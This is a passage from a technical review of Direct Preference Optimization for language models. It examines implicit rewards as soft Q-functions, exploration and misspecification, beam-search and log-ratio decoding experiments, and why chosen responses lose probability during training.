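| Expected reward minus KL penalty | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.240 |

The loss on this pair is minimal, yet training has achieved only about 15% of the possible improvement. With $c=0$ everywhere, the Bellman errors are 0.277 and −1.859 for the two tokens of AA, and −0.385 and −1.196 for those of BA. Each pair of errors sums to about −1.58, so the margin is correct. AB never appears in the data, and its total error is 0.11, so the model greatly overrates it relative to AA. Training has also made A unlikely after B, although BA and BB are equally good.

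Xie and colleagues turn this into a formula for how far a policy falls short. Let $D(y)$ be a response's total log ratio minus its true reward, $J(\pi)$ the policy's expected reward minus KL penalty, and $\nu$ any distribution over responses, such as the training data. Then

$$V(x)-J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\nu}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\Big]+\mathbb E_{\pi}[D(y)]-\mathbb E_{\nu}[D(y)].\tag{15}$$

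The last two terms compare errors on the model's own responses with errors on the data. In the example, the first term is −0.34 and the difference between the other two is 0.55, which gives a shortfall of 0.21. A model with low error on the dataset can therefore still fall short of the optimum if it overestimates the value of its own responses.

### Coverage and exploration

Online DPO, the obvious remedy, can fail because it samples from the current policy with no incentive to try anything new. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration. In their two-action problem, the model may therefore never try the better action. The same is true of ordinary offline DPO and of iterative DPO, which collects labels in larger batches.

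In each round, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. It adds $\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i)$ to the loss, where the $\tilde y_i$ are the reference's responses. Minimising this term moves probability away from the reference's usual responses and toward responses that the data have not yet ruled out.

The guarantee for XPO rests on three conditions:

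- Realizability: the optimal policy is one of the policies that the model can represent. By equation (4), this is the same as being able to represent the reward up to a prompt constant.
- Bounded ratios: the size of a response's total log ratio never exceeds some limit $V_{\max}$.
- Coverability: there is a single distribution over responses that gives each response at least $1/C$ of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. The smallest such $C$ measures how hard exploration is.

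The number of rounds needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum then grows roughly as $C/\epsilon^2$ times the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. It also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and Xie and colleagues attribute this exponential growth to the Bradley-Terry model. The distribution in the definition of $C$ doesn't have to be the reference policy. In the two-action problem, $C$ is at most 2 because a uniform distribution gives each action probability 1/2, whereas the coverage coefficient of the reference policy can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. In a small experiment, XPO matched other online variants of DPO while using less preference data.

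All of this assumes deterministic transitions. With random ones, the luck term of equation (9) joins the Bellman errors in each response's total.

### When no available policy fits the reward

Realizability fails if the network cannot represent the optimal policy, and more data does not fix this. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest implicit reward the model can represent, meaning the one with the smallest KL divergence between true and predicted preferences, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The reward it finds therefore depends on how often each pair was compared.

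In one example, a prompt has three responses, worth 3 (best), 2 (middle) and 1 (worst). The reference model gives each response the same probability. The trained model has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities for the best, middle and worst responses are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^\theta$ and 1. Increasing $\theta$ makes the middle response more likely relative to the worst, but it always makes the best response less likely.

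Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the middle and worst responses. Their true reward gap is 1, so with $\beta=1$ DPO sets $\theta=1$. The model then writes the best response 9% of the time, down from 33%, and its expected reward falls from 2 to 1.85. Maximising the KL-penalised objective over the same one-parameter family gives $\theta\approx-1$, which makes the best response 67% likely and raises the expected reward to 2.42. If most comparisons had been between the middle and best responses instead, DPO would have set $\theta=-0.5$, moving $\theta$ in the right direction.

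This failure can occur without noise, a shortage of labels or a faulty optimiser. It also occurs despite good coverage, since the reference gives every response a probability of one third. The KL bound of Blondel and colleagues doesn't rule it out, because that bound is useful only if the logits can get close to the correct ones.

A large language model has billions of parameters, so an example with one parameter proves only that the failure is possible. Gopalan and colleagues argue that realizability will still typically fail, because there are far more possible responses than parameters. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the training set. A penalty restricts these offsets to reward changes that, to first order, would not change the RLHF solution. The offsets can then account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express.

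Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When trained on MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's large gains over DPO don't establish that misspecification caused the gap. Its offset for each response also lets the model leave mislabelled or unusually hard pairs unfitted, which could help even a model that can represent the true reward.

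### Paraphrases and unfamiliar domains

A network that can represent the right reward may still generalize poorly to responses outside the training data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss. The explicit model scores a response by applying a linear layer to the network's hidden representation of the complete response.

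In a controlled test, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected ones were four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, including on new prompts. When paraphrases replaced the original responses, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models nearly always reversed the preference.

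Suppose every response is one token long and training changes only the output weights, which turn the hidden representation into logits. Both tokens in a pair follow the same prompt, so the softmax normaliser cancels from the DPO margin, and each gradient update changes only those two tokens' weights. Two tokens that never appeared in training keep equal implicit rewards, so the model ranks them with exactly 50% accuracy. An explicit reward model can do better because it scores an unseen token by how its hidden representation compares with those of the training responses. With longer responses, the same analysis shows that raising the reward of one response can lower the reward of another with the same meaning but different words.

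Razin and colleagues then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on real preference data. The table gives their average accuracy in choosing the better response. "Changed wording" means paraphrases or translations for the models trained on UltraFeedback, and a different set of maths solutions for those trained on RewardMATH.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
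|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is the best evidence for implicit rewards, which were ten points better there. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Still, the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording fits poorly with the Q-function reading, because at the optimum two complete responses with the same reward have the same total log ratio, however differently they are worded.

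### Learning a Q-function instead of a reward

Another explanation for the gap is that DPO has to learn a harder function. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO give the same policy if their reward models can express the same set of rewards, optimisation is exact and the policy class contains the solution. They then investigate why RLHF does better in practice.

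The experiments train Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO both offline and online to keep the optimiser the same. In the online version, the policy writes 25 summaries per prompt, an explicit reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become a new training pair. The reward model was trained on the same human preferences as offline DPO, so this adds no human judgements. Online training still had a higher win rate, by 10 to 12 points across dataset sizes. It also improved models already trained with offline DPO.

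The explicit reward models predicted held-out preferences better than the sum of a policy's log-probabilities did, and adding DPO's reference term made the predictions even worse. Swamy and colleagues argue that this is because a soft Q-function has to capture more than a score for a finished response does. In a maze, for example, it is easier to check that a finished route reaches the exit without crossing a wall than to choose the right direction at every square, which requires knowing what lies ahead.

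Blondel and colleagues count operations to show how much harder it is to compute Q-values from rewards than rewards from Q-values. Swamy and colleagues argue that this difference also affects how much data training needs. If a simple reward explains the preferences, RLHF only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all policies, including those whose implied reward is very complicated.

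This hypothesis predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, and online training gained about one point at most. They also tried a reward that counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. To predict that reward accurately, a reward model would have to encode the human summary, and a model that encoded it could output it directly. Online training brought no improvement in this test, although an extra pass of offline DPO helped slightly. These results fit the prediction, but both tests also changed the source of the preference labels.

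Razin and colleagues dispute part of this explanation, having found that a model can learn to judge responses through log ratios without learning to write good ones. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally believed to be hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but the underlying language model never generated a correct cycle.

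Their proof shows that a model can score correct responses higher by a margin $\delta$ while raising their total probability by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, which would raise a probability of $10^{-12}$ to only about $2\times10^{-8}$. The exact optimal policy for a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest can't raise the probability by more than this factor either. So a model that scores correct responses higher but rarely generates them isn't necessarily far from the KL-penalised optimum.

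The two positions are largely compatible. Ranking two complete responses correctly requires only that the difference in their total errors be too small to reverse the order, which is a much weaker requirement than an accurate Q-value at every prefix. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may still explain why DPO produces worse policies than RLHF, but they object to using it to explain why implicit rewards rank responses worse.

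### Training on every prefix

Two papers from 2026 try to constrain the values inside a response directly. *TokenRatio* assumes that the Bradley-Terry model applies at each position: the next token of the chosen response beats the next token of the rejected one, with a probability that depends on the difference in their scores. In one version, the score is the reference policy's Q-value. The two tokens usually follow different prefixes, so the normalisers no longer cancel, and the difference between the two optimal log ratios is

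$$Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s^w,a^w)-Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s^l,a^l)-\beta\log\frac{Z(s^w)}{Z(s^l)}.\tag{16}$$

Here $Z(s)$ is the average of $e^{Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)/\beta}$ over next tokens drawn from the reference policy. A small network on top of the language model's last layer estimates $\log Z$ for each prefix. If the chosen response already has the better prefix, this correction reduces the credit its next token gets. A second version uses the reference policy's advantage as the score, and its correction depends on how far the optimal policy departs from the reference at each prefix.

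The paper reports better alignment and more varied output than earlier methods on chat and summarisation tasks. But its method uses the reference policy's Q-function, so its target differs from the optimal policy in the token-level derivation of DPO. In the two-token example, the target policy starts with A 50% of the time instead of 61%. The method also applies the annotators' verdict on the whole response at every position, so the tokens in a bad sentence still count as preferred if the response was chosen.

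Earlier implicit reward models for reasoning fit only the total log ratio of a complete solution. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* introduces IPVRM, which is trained to predict at every prefix whether the solution eventually succeeded, using the average log ratio of the tokens so far. A correct opening in a failed solution gets a negative label, but the same opening also appears in successful solutions, so over many samples the labels reflect its chance of success.

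The table compares IPVRM with a DPO-trained reward model. The first pair of columns gives average accuracy when each model picks the best of several sampled solutions, and the second pair gives the average score for locating errors on ProcessBench.

| Base model | Picking solutions, DPO | Picking solutions, IPVRM | Locating errors, DPO | Locating errors, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
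| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.9 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

The DPO models rank complete solutions almost as well as IPVRM but are clearly worse at finding where a solution goes wrong, which is the pattern that cancelling errors would produce. However, the solutions to be ranked came from the same model as the training data, whereas the ProcessBench solutions have a different format. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the sensitivity to wording that Razin and colleagues found. IPVRM's advantage in locating errors is also much smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model, at 3.2 points compared with 11.3 for the smallest Qwen model.

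Better prefix scores also helped in reinforcement learning. When GRPO used them alongside the correctness of the final answer, Qwen3-8B averaged 36.3% on five sets of maths problems, compared with 34.3% with the DPO model's scores and 33.5% with correctness alone. However, IPVRM's token scores are still not soft advantages. If the average log ratio is 2 at both token 100 and token 101, the predicted chance of success hasn't changed, but the running total has risen from 200 to 202, so the new token scores 2. The paper describes these scores as a local training signal, not as changes in probability.

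*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* criticizes training the log ratio on response totals and then reading off values for individual tokens, but not the log ratio itself. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) defend the token values too. Earlier work had found that DPO's token rewards can give too much weight to punctuation and line breaks, which Zhao et al. attribute to measuring the rewards too early in training. They tracked the log ratios throughout a DPO run and found that which tokens had the largest values changed considerably, while the ranking gradually approached its final form.

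That shows the scores stabilize, but they could stabilize at wrong values, and any ranking must match the final one perfectly once training ends. In a second, more informative measurement, a token's log ratio fluctuated more over the latter half of training where the reference model was less certain of the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a small network to weight each token in the DPO loss according to the size of its log ratio and the reference model's uncertainty.

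With one of two sources of preference labels, this raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6%, but lowered its score on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, from 8.2 to 6.9. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the token rewards are not unique under shaping and that the prefix normalisers no longer cancel when the weights are unequal. Their chat results support using the log ratio as a rough guide to which tokens matter, but it can serve that purpose even if its values are far from the optimal soft advantages.

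## The prediction about beam search

If a DPO-trained model's probabilities encode a soft Q-function, searching for text that is likely under the model should also find text that people prefer. Rafailov and colleagues derived this prediction and tested it with beam search, a standard method of looking for a likely response.

### How beam search works

Greedy decoding adds the most likely next token at each step and never changes earlier tokens. Beam search keeps several unfinished responses, called beams. At each step it extends every beam with every possible token, sums each result's token log-probabilities, and keeps the $K$ results with the highest totals. With $K=1$ this is greedy decoding. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that two to five beams are usually enough, and that sampling is now more common for open-ended text because its output is more varied.

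### Likelihood as reward plus value

Adding up equation (3) over the first $k$ tokens of a response and moving the reference policy to the right side gives

$$\beta\log\pi^*(a_0,\dots,a_{k-1}\mid x)=\sum_{t<k}r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\sum_{t<k}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_k)-V(x).\tag{17}$$

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt. Ranking prefixes by their likelihood under $\pi^*$ therefore ranks them by the reward so far, plus the scaled log-probability under the reference, plus the value of what can still follow. A search with an explicit reward model and an exact soft value function would use the same score. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that likelihood search on the optimal policy is equivalent to methods such as Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which usually need a separately trained value function. The equivalence is between the scores, and two search procedures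 can still explore different prefixes. (The printed version has $-V(s_0)$ where the algebra gives $+V(s_0)$, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

For complete responses, the 2023 formula already gives this result, since $\beta\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=R(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-V(x)$. It identifies the finished response with the highest score, but doesn't justify relying on the likelihood of an unfinished one. The Bellman equation does, because $V(s_k)$ forecasts how well the response can still turn out.

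The most likely response doesn't always have the highest reward, because its probability also depends on the reference model. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the exact $\pi^*$ gives the worse of two responses a higher probability if that response is sufficiently more likely under the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reward gap of 1, it must be more than 22,000 times as likely as the better one. Over 100 tokens, that takes an average factor of only about 1.1 per token.

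Searching on the log ratio alone drops the reference term. The score of a prefix is then the reward so far plus $V(s_k)-V(x)$, and the complete response with the highest score has the highest reward. But this score does not keep the search close to text that is likely under the reference model.

In a trained model, both scores also contain the Bellman errors of the tokens so far, which DPO does not constrain directly.

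### Where greedy search fails

Even with exact values, the highest-valued prefix does not always lead to the best response. Suppose the reference is uniform, $\beta=1$, and the rewards are 1 for AA and AB, 1.5 for BA and −3 for BB. The soft value of A is 1, and that of B is $\log(\tfrac12e^{1.5}+\tfrac12e^{-3})\approx0.82$.

| Response | Reward | Probability of first token | Probability of response |
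|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 0.545 | 0.273 |
| AB | 1 | 0.545 | 0.273 |
| BA | 1.5 | 0.455 | 0.450 |
| BB | −3 | 0.455 | 0.005 |

Greedy search takes A and ends with a reward of 1. It misses BA, which has the highest probability and the highest reward. Beam search with two beams keeps A and B, compares all four responses and finds BA. Greedy search also does worse here than random sampling from $\pi^*$, which has an average reward of 1.20.

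The problem is that the soft value is calculated for a policy that samples the later tokens, whereas a search chooses them. The policy splits its probability between two equally good endings after A, but puts nearly all of it on one ending after B. To find the most likely response, greedy search would have to add $\beta$ times the log-probability of the best ending to each soft value, which gives 0.31 for A and 0.81 for B. The problem gets smaller as $\beta$ shrinks and the soft value approaches the maximum. With $\beta=0.1$, the soft value of B is about 1.43, and greedy search finds BA.

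Widening the beam does not always solve the problem. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example in which beam search scores prefixes with an exact value function but leaves out the reference term. For any beam width up to $2^{H/2-1}$, the search has discarded every prefix with a particular first token by halfway through a response of $H$ tokens. For a 40-token response, that limit is more than 500,000 beams. Sampling from $\pi^*$ can do substantially better in this case.

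### The 2024 experiment

Rafailov and colleagues tested beam search on Pythia 2.8B models trained with DPO on Reddit TL;DR, using three values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts against the summaries that people had preferred in the dataset. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over one beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers.

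The printed samples show both effects. In one post, a security guard describes helping a man in a wheelchair, whom he would have missed if he had been wearing headphones, as he had on other days. The one-beam summary wrongly says that he was wearing them. The five-beam summary gets this right, mostly by copying sentences from the post. For a post about a woman who pricked her hand on a syringe at work, the 20-beam output gives a summary and then starts copying the post from the beginning.

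The gain at five beams is probably real. With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 percentage points, and the gain appeared at all three values of $\beta$. Its cause is less clear, because the one-beam summaries were sampled at temperature 1.0, so moving to five beams also made unlikely tokens rarer. Greedy decoding would also make them rarer, without any search, but the experiment has no greedy baseline.

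The same paper repeats the test on GPT-J-6B, a model that CarperAI had tuned with PPO on the same task. Two beams gave a higher win rate and shorter summaries than one. With five and seven beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer. Equation (17) applies to any policy close to $\pi^*$, regardless of how it was trained, so a similar pattern for PPO fits the theory. For the same reason, a gain from beam search is not evidence about DPO specifically.

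### Over-optimisation or poor modes

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimisation of a learned reward. An imperfect reward overrates some responses, and a wider search is more likely to find them. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a 2026 survey, similarly says of tree search in general that extra search with an imperfect reward can lower accuracy. Rafailov and colleagues also discuss V-STaR, a method in which a DPO-trained model ranks solutions written by a different model. They suggest that this separation helps prevent such exploitation of the reward.

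An older explanation, which involves no learned reward, is that a language model's most likely output, called its mode, is often poor. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) showed this for neural machine translation in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, using an exact search. A translation's total log-probability can only fall as it gets longer, so the search can safely discard any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one found so far. Beam search had missed the most likely translation for more than half of the sentences. These misses often helped, because the most likely translation was frequently the empty string. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) also describes the empty string as commonly the top-scoring output.

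*If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (Meister, Cotterell and Vieira, 2020) proposes that beam search works because its limited width favours text that spreads information evenly across words, as people tend to do. According to *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023), translation quality in the 2020 paper's experiments was strongly related to the variance of the words' surprisal (negative log-probability). On this account, a modest beam improves the text and an exhaustive search makes it worse, which matches the pattern in the 2024 experiment.

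The direction of the length change seems to favour over-optimisation, but it doesn't establish that as the cause. In an English-German example in *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), quality peaked at ten beams and then fell because the translations became too short, whereas the DPO summaries became too long. But a likelihood search can also favour long outputs that contain copied text, because copying barely lowers the log-probability. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.99 each lower it by about 1 in total, about as much as a single token with a probability of 0.37. Many implementations of beam search also divide the score by the response's length, which would favour long stretches of copying. Rafailov and colleagues do not report whether theirs did.

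Beam search can also fail badly in models with no preference training. In *Supervised Optimism Correction*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five-beam search with greedy decoding on maths problems. The table gives accuracy for three pretrained models and for one of them after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with and without their proposed method.

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, five beams | MATH-500, greedy | MATH-500, five beams |
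|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-1.5B | 48.7 | 56.1 | 23.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 77.0 | 51.5 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.3 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SFT | 87.3 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SFT with correction | 86.7 | 87.9 | 53.4 | 60.4 |

Zhang and colleagues blame overestimated Q-values. They treat the logits as a Q-function and use the Bellman equation to write the log-probability of a prefix as the Q-value of its last token minus the value of the prompt. This holds only if the logits satisfy the equation with zero reward before the end of the sequence, and pretraining does not enforce that. Their correction adds a loss that raises the log-sum-exp of the logits on demonstrated text. Training on this loss raises each logit in proportion to the token's current probability, so it also sharpens the model's predictions. That could improve beam search whether or not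 the logits are Q-values.

A third possibility is noise in the scores. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) model a search that chooses between one correct reasoning step and many incorrect ones. If the correct step is better by $\Delta$ and each score has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, they estimate that search stops helping beyond about $1+e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$ candidates. That limit is between two and three candidates when $\Delta=\sigma$ and about 91 when $\Delta=3\sigma$.

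They tested two scores on 5,975 questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With four beams and a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points. With the models' own perplexity, a length-adjusted measure of likelihood, accuracy changed by 0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points. Independent noise in the scores can't explain a fall below the accuracy of a single sample, because however large the noise, the highest-scoring step is correct at least as often as one picked at random. A real decline would require a score that systematically favours wrong steps, as likelihood would if fluent mistakes were common. The two declines are also less than 1.5 times their combined standard errors, so they may be due to chance.

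One experiment could separate over-optimisation from poor modes. For any trained model,

$$\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

so any extra likelihood that a wider beam finds splits exactly into implicit reward and reference likelihood. One would run the same beam widths on a DPO model and on its reference, with a greedy baseline and a fixed rule about length, and have people judge the outputs. Over-optimisation predicts that the implicit reward keeps rising while the judged quality falls. Poor modes predict that the extra likelihood comes mainly from the reference term, and that the reference model's own outputs get worse at similar widths. Both could contribute, and the 2024 experiment does not report this split.

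### Later tests of plain beam search

Two later studies did not reproduce the large gain. In *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024), Zhou, Liu and colleagues tried plain beam search with 4 or 16 beams on four instruction-tuned Llama models. Compared with ordinary sampling, beam search changed the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by between −1.0 and +0.5 points, and slightly lowered the scores from two separate reward models in every case. They suggest that the reward implicit in these models may not match the preferences that GPT-4 Turbo approximates.

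Berdoz and colleagues tested DPO-trained models, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and three preference datasets, and scored the outputs with reward models. Adding beams changed the scores only slightly, with no meaningful improvement. Standard beam search with one beam is greedy decoding, so the 2024 gain may have come mostly from the move away from random sampling. This result does not prove that, because the two studies also used different tasks, models and judges.

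### Searching on the log ratio

Zhou and colleagues guide a large model using the log ratio between the probabilities that a small tuned model and its untuned version assign to the same text. Their search keeps $W$ unfinished responses. The large model samples $K$ continuations of each, all with a fixed number of tokens, and the total log ratio from the small pair determines which $W$ to keep. Because the large model samples every continuation, the search stays near text that it would write, without an explicit reference term. The method also doesn't require the large model's probabilities, so it works through an ordinary text interface.

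With infinitely long continuations and one beam, the method becomes best-of-$N$ sampling, which applies the same log ratio only to complete responses. Comparing the two methods therefore tests whether scores for unfinished responses are useful. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, using two DPO-trained 7-billion-parameter guides, Zephyr and Tulu. Both methods sampled the same number of responses in parallel.

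| Guided model | No guide | Zephyr, best-of-$N$ | Zephyr, search | Tulu, best-of-$N$ | Tulu, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

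Search did better in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.5 points, though the guides' own win rates were only 13.2% and 9.5%. This is better evidence for interpreting prefix scores as values than the plain beam-search results, because both methods compared here use the same score and differ only in whether they apply it to unfinished text. However, the theory fits only loosely, because $V$ in equation (8) predicts how the small reference model would finish a response, and here a larger model finishes it.

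The best settings also depended on the task. With 16 candidates per step, keeping one response and sampling 16 continuations worked best for writing positive film reviews. For summaries, keeping eight responses and sampling two continuations of each worked best. Zhou and colleagues think this helps the search avoid local optima.

Berdoz and colleagues apply the log ratio to the tuned model itself. At each step, their method, alignment-aware decoding, keeps only tokens at least 10% as likely as the model's most likely token, then picks the one with the highest log ratio. The filter matters because a ratio can be large when both probabilities are tiny. If DPO training raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its log ratio is 4.6, while a correct next word that was already nearly certain scores about zero. If the log ratios were exact soft advantages, the rare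 token would be the better choice, but after training on limited data the increase may be an accident.

In their main experiments, with four models and six preference datasets, this method had a higher average reward than greedy decoding in all 24 settings. When people compared responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they preferred this method to greedy decoding of the DPO model 58.7% of the time. The models in the main experiments were trained on only 10% of the preference data, with updates only to small added modules (LoRA adapters). With full fine-tuning, the advantage over greedy decoding was generally smaller but present in all 12 settings.

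When Berdoz and colleagues ran beam search on the log ratio, scores fell quickly as they added beams, even with a stricter filter. More beams helped only after they switched the log ratio off wherever the next token was highly predictable. This is fairly direct evidence that a search can over-optimise DPO's implicit reward, at least when the reference term is absent. They also report mixed results on PPO-trained models. PPO and DPO give the same policy at the exact optimum, so log-ratio decoding should work equally well for both in that case.

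### Proxy tuning

The log ratio can also change a model's probabilities without any search. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) adds the difference between the logits of a small tuned model and its untuned version to the logits of a large base model. The resulting policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(a\mid s)}=\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta},$$

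where the last step assumes that the small tuned model is exactly optimal and $A$ is its soft advantage. Rafailov and colleagues use this reading to connect proxy tuning with methods that train a separate value model. They raise the ratio to the power $\beta$, which should turn the exponent into $A$, but the printed formula has $\beta A$.

Proxy tuning does not generally give the optimal policy for the large model, because the advantage depends on how the small reference finishes a response. Suppose the small models are the reference and optimal policy from the greedy-search example, and the large model differs from the reference only by writing A after B 90% of the time. Starting with B is now much safer, and the large model's optimal policy would start with B 60% of the time. Proxy tuning still starts with B only 45% of the time, because it takes the first token's advantage from the small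 reference, which writes BB as often as BA.

The approximation can still be useful. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) uses a version that works on bytes, so the models no longer need to share a vocabulary. The proxy-tuned Llama 3.1 consistently outperformed both the untuned base model and the small tuned model. Zhou and colleagues found much less benefit for large models that already follow instructions. With either guide, the win rate of Llama-2-70B-chat stayed within 0.7 points of its original 16.2%.

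### Controlled decoding with a trained value function

Instead of reading values from log ratios, one can train a value function. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) keeps the language model frozen and trains a separate prefix scorer to predict the reward of a response from its beginning. One version learns from responses the base model completed. Another uses Bellman-style updates and can learn from responses collected elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues call their gain from five beams comparable to the gains in that paper, but the results come from separate experiments.

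The first version's target also differs from DPO's. Fitting the average reward of the base model's completions gives the base model's ordinary value function. In the greedy-search example, that value is 1 for A and −0.75 for B, a much larger gap than between the soft values of 1 and 0.82. The best attainable reward is higher for B, at 1.5 compared with 1 for A.

*KARL* (2026) applies a form of this approach to agents that search for information. A 4-billion-parameter model learns to predict, at each token the agent writes, whether the attempt will succeed. During generation, the agent proposes two continuations at each step and keeps the one with the higher predicted chance of success. The agent repeats the whole search several times and combines the results. The predictor learns from the outcomes of the agent's own attempts, so its scores for unfinished attempts have a direct training target,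 which DPO's prefix scores lack.

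## The prediction that chosen responses become less likely

During DPO training, the probability of the chosen responses, which annotators preferred, often falls. The rejected responses usually lose probability faster, so the margin grows and the loss goes down. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. If the chosen response's log ratio falls from 0 to −5 and the rejected response's falls from 0 to −10, the margin is 5, the same as if the first had risen to 5 and the second had stayed at 0.

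Rafailov and colleagues argue that we should expect chosen responses to become less likely. Several other groups have since traced this decline to causes that have little to do with soft Q-functions.

### An average that has to fall

The argument starts from the definition of the KL divergence. Averaging the log ratio over responses drawn from the reference policy gives

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big).\tag{18}$$

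The paper states this for the next token at one prefix, and summing over tokens extends it to whole responses. This divergence averages over the reference's responses, whereas the penalty in the RLHF objective averages over the trained policy's. When training starts, the two policies are equal, so both sides are zero. Once they differ, the divergence is positive, so the average log ratio is negative.

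The second step connects the reference's own responses to the chosen ones. People often make the reference by fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses in the preference data. If the chosen responses then resemble samples from the reference, the left side of (18) is their average implicit reward, which must fall below zero.

Rafailov and colleagues support this with training curves for Pythia 2.8B on the Reddit summaries. When they used supervised fine-tuning before DPO, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected summaries both declined while the margin between them grew. When they skipped this stage, the average implicit reward showed little trend and the chosen summaries' reward stayed above zero. They saw a similar contrast for Contrastive Preference Learning on a bin-picking robot task, where the implicit rewards rose if training skipped the supervised stage.

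### What the identity predicts

Equation (18) holds for any two policies with full support. It doesn't depend on a Bellman equation, tokens or preferences. It is true however badly the model was trained, as is the claim that a language model is always an optimal soft Q-function. The falling curves are therefore not evidence that a DPO model has learned a Q-function, although the 2024 paper lists them among the practical insights from its theory.

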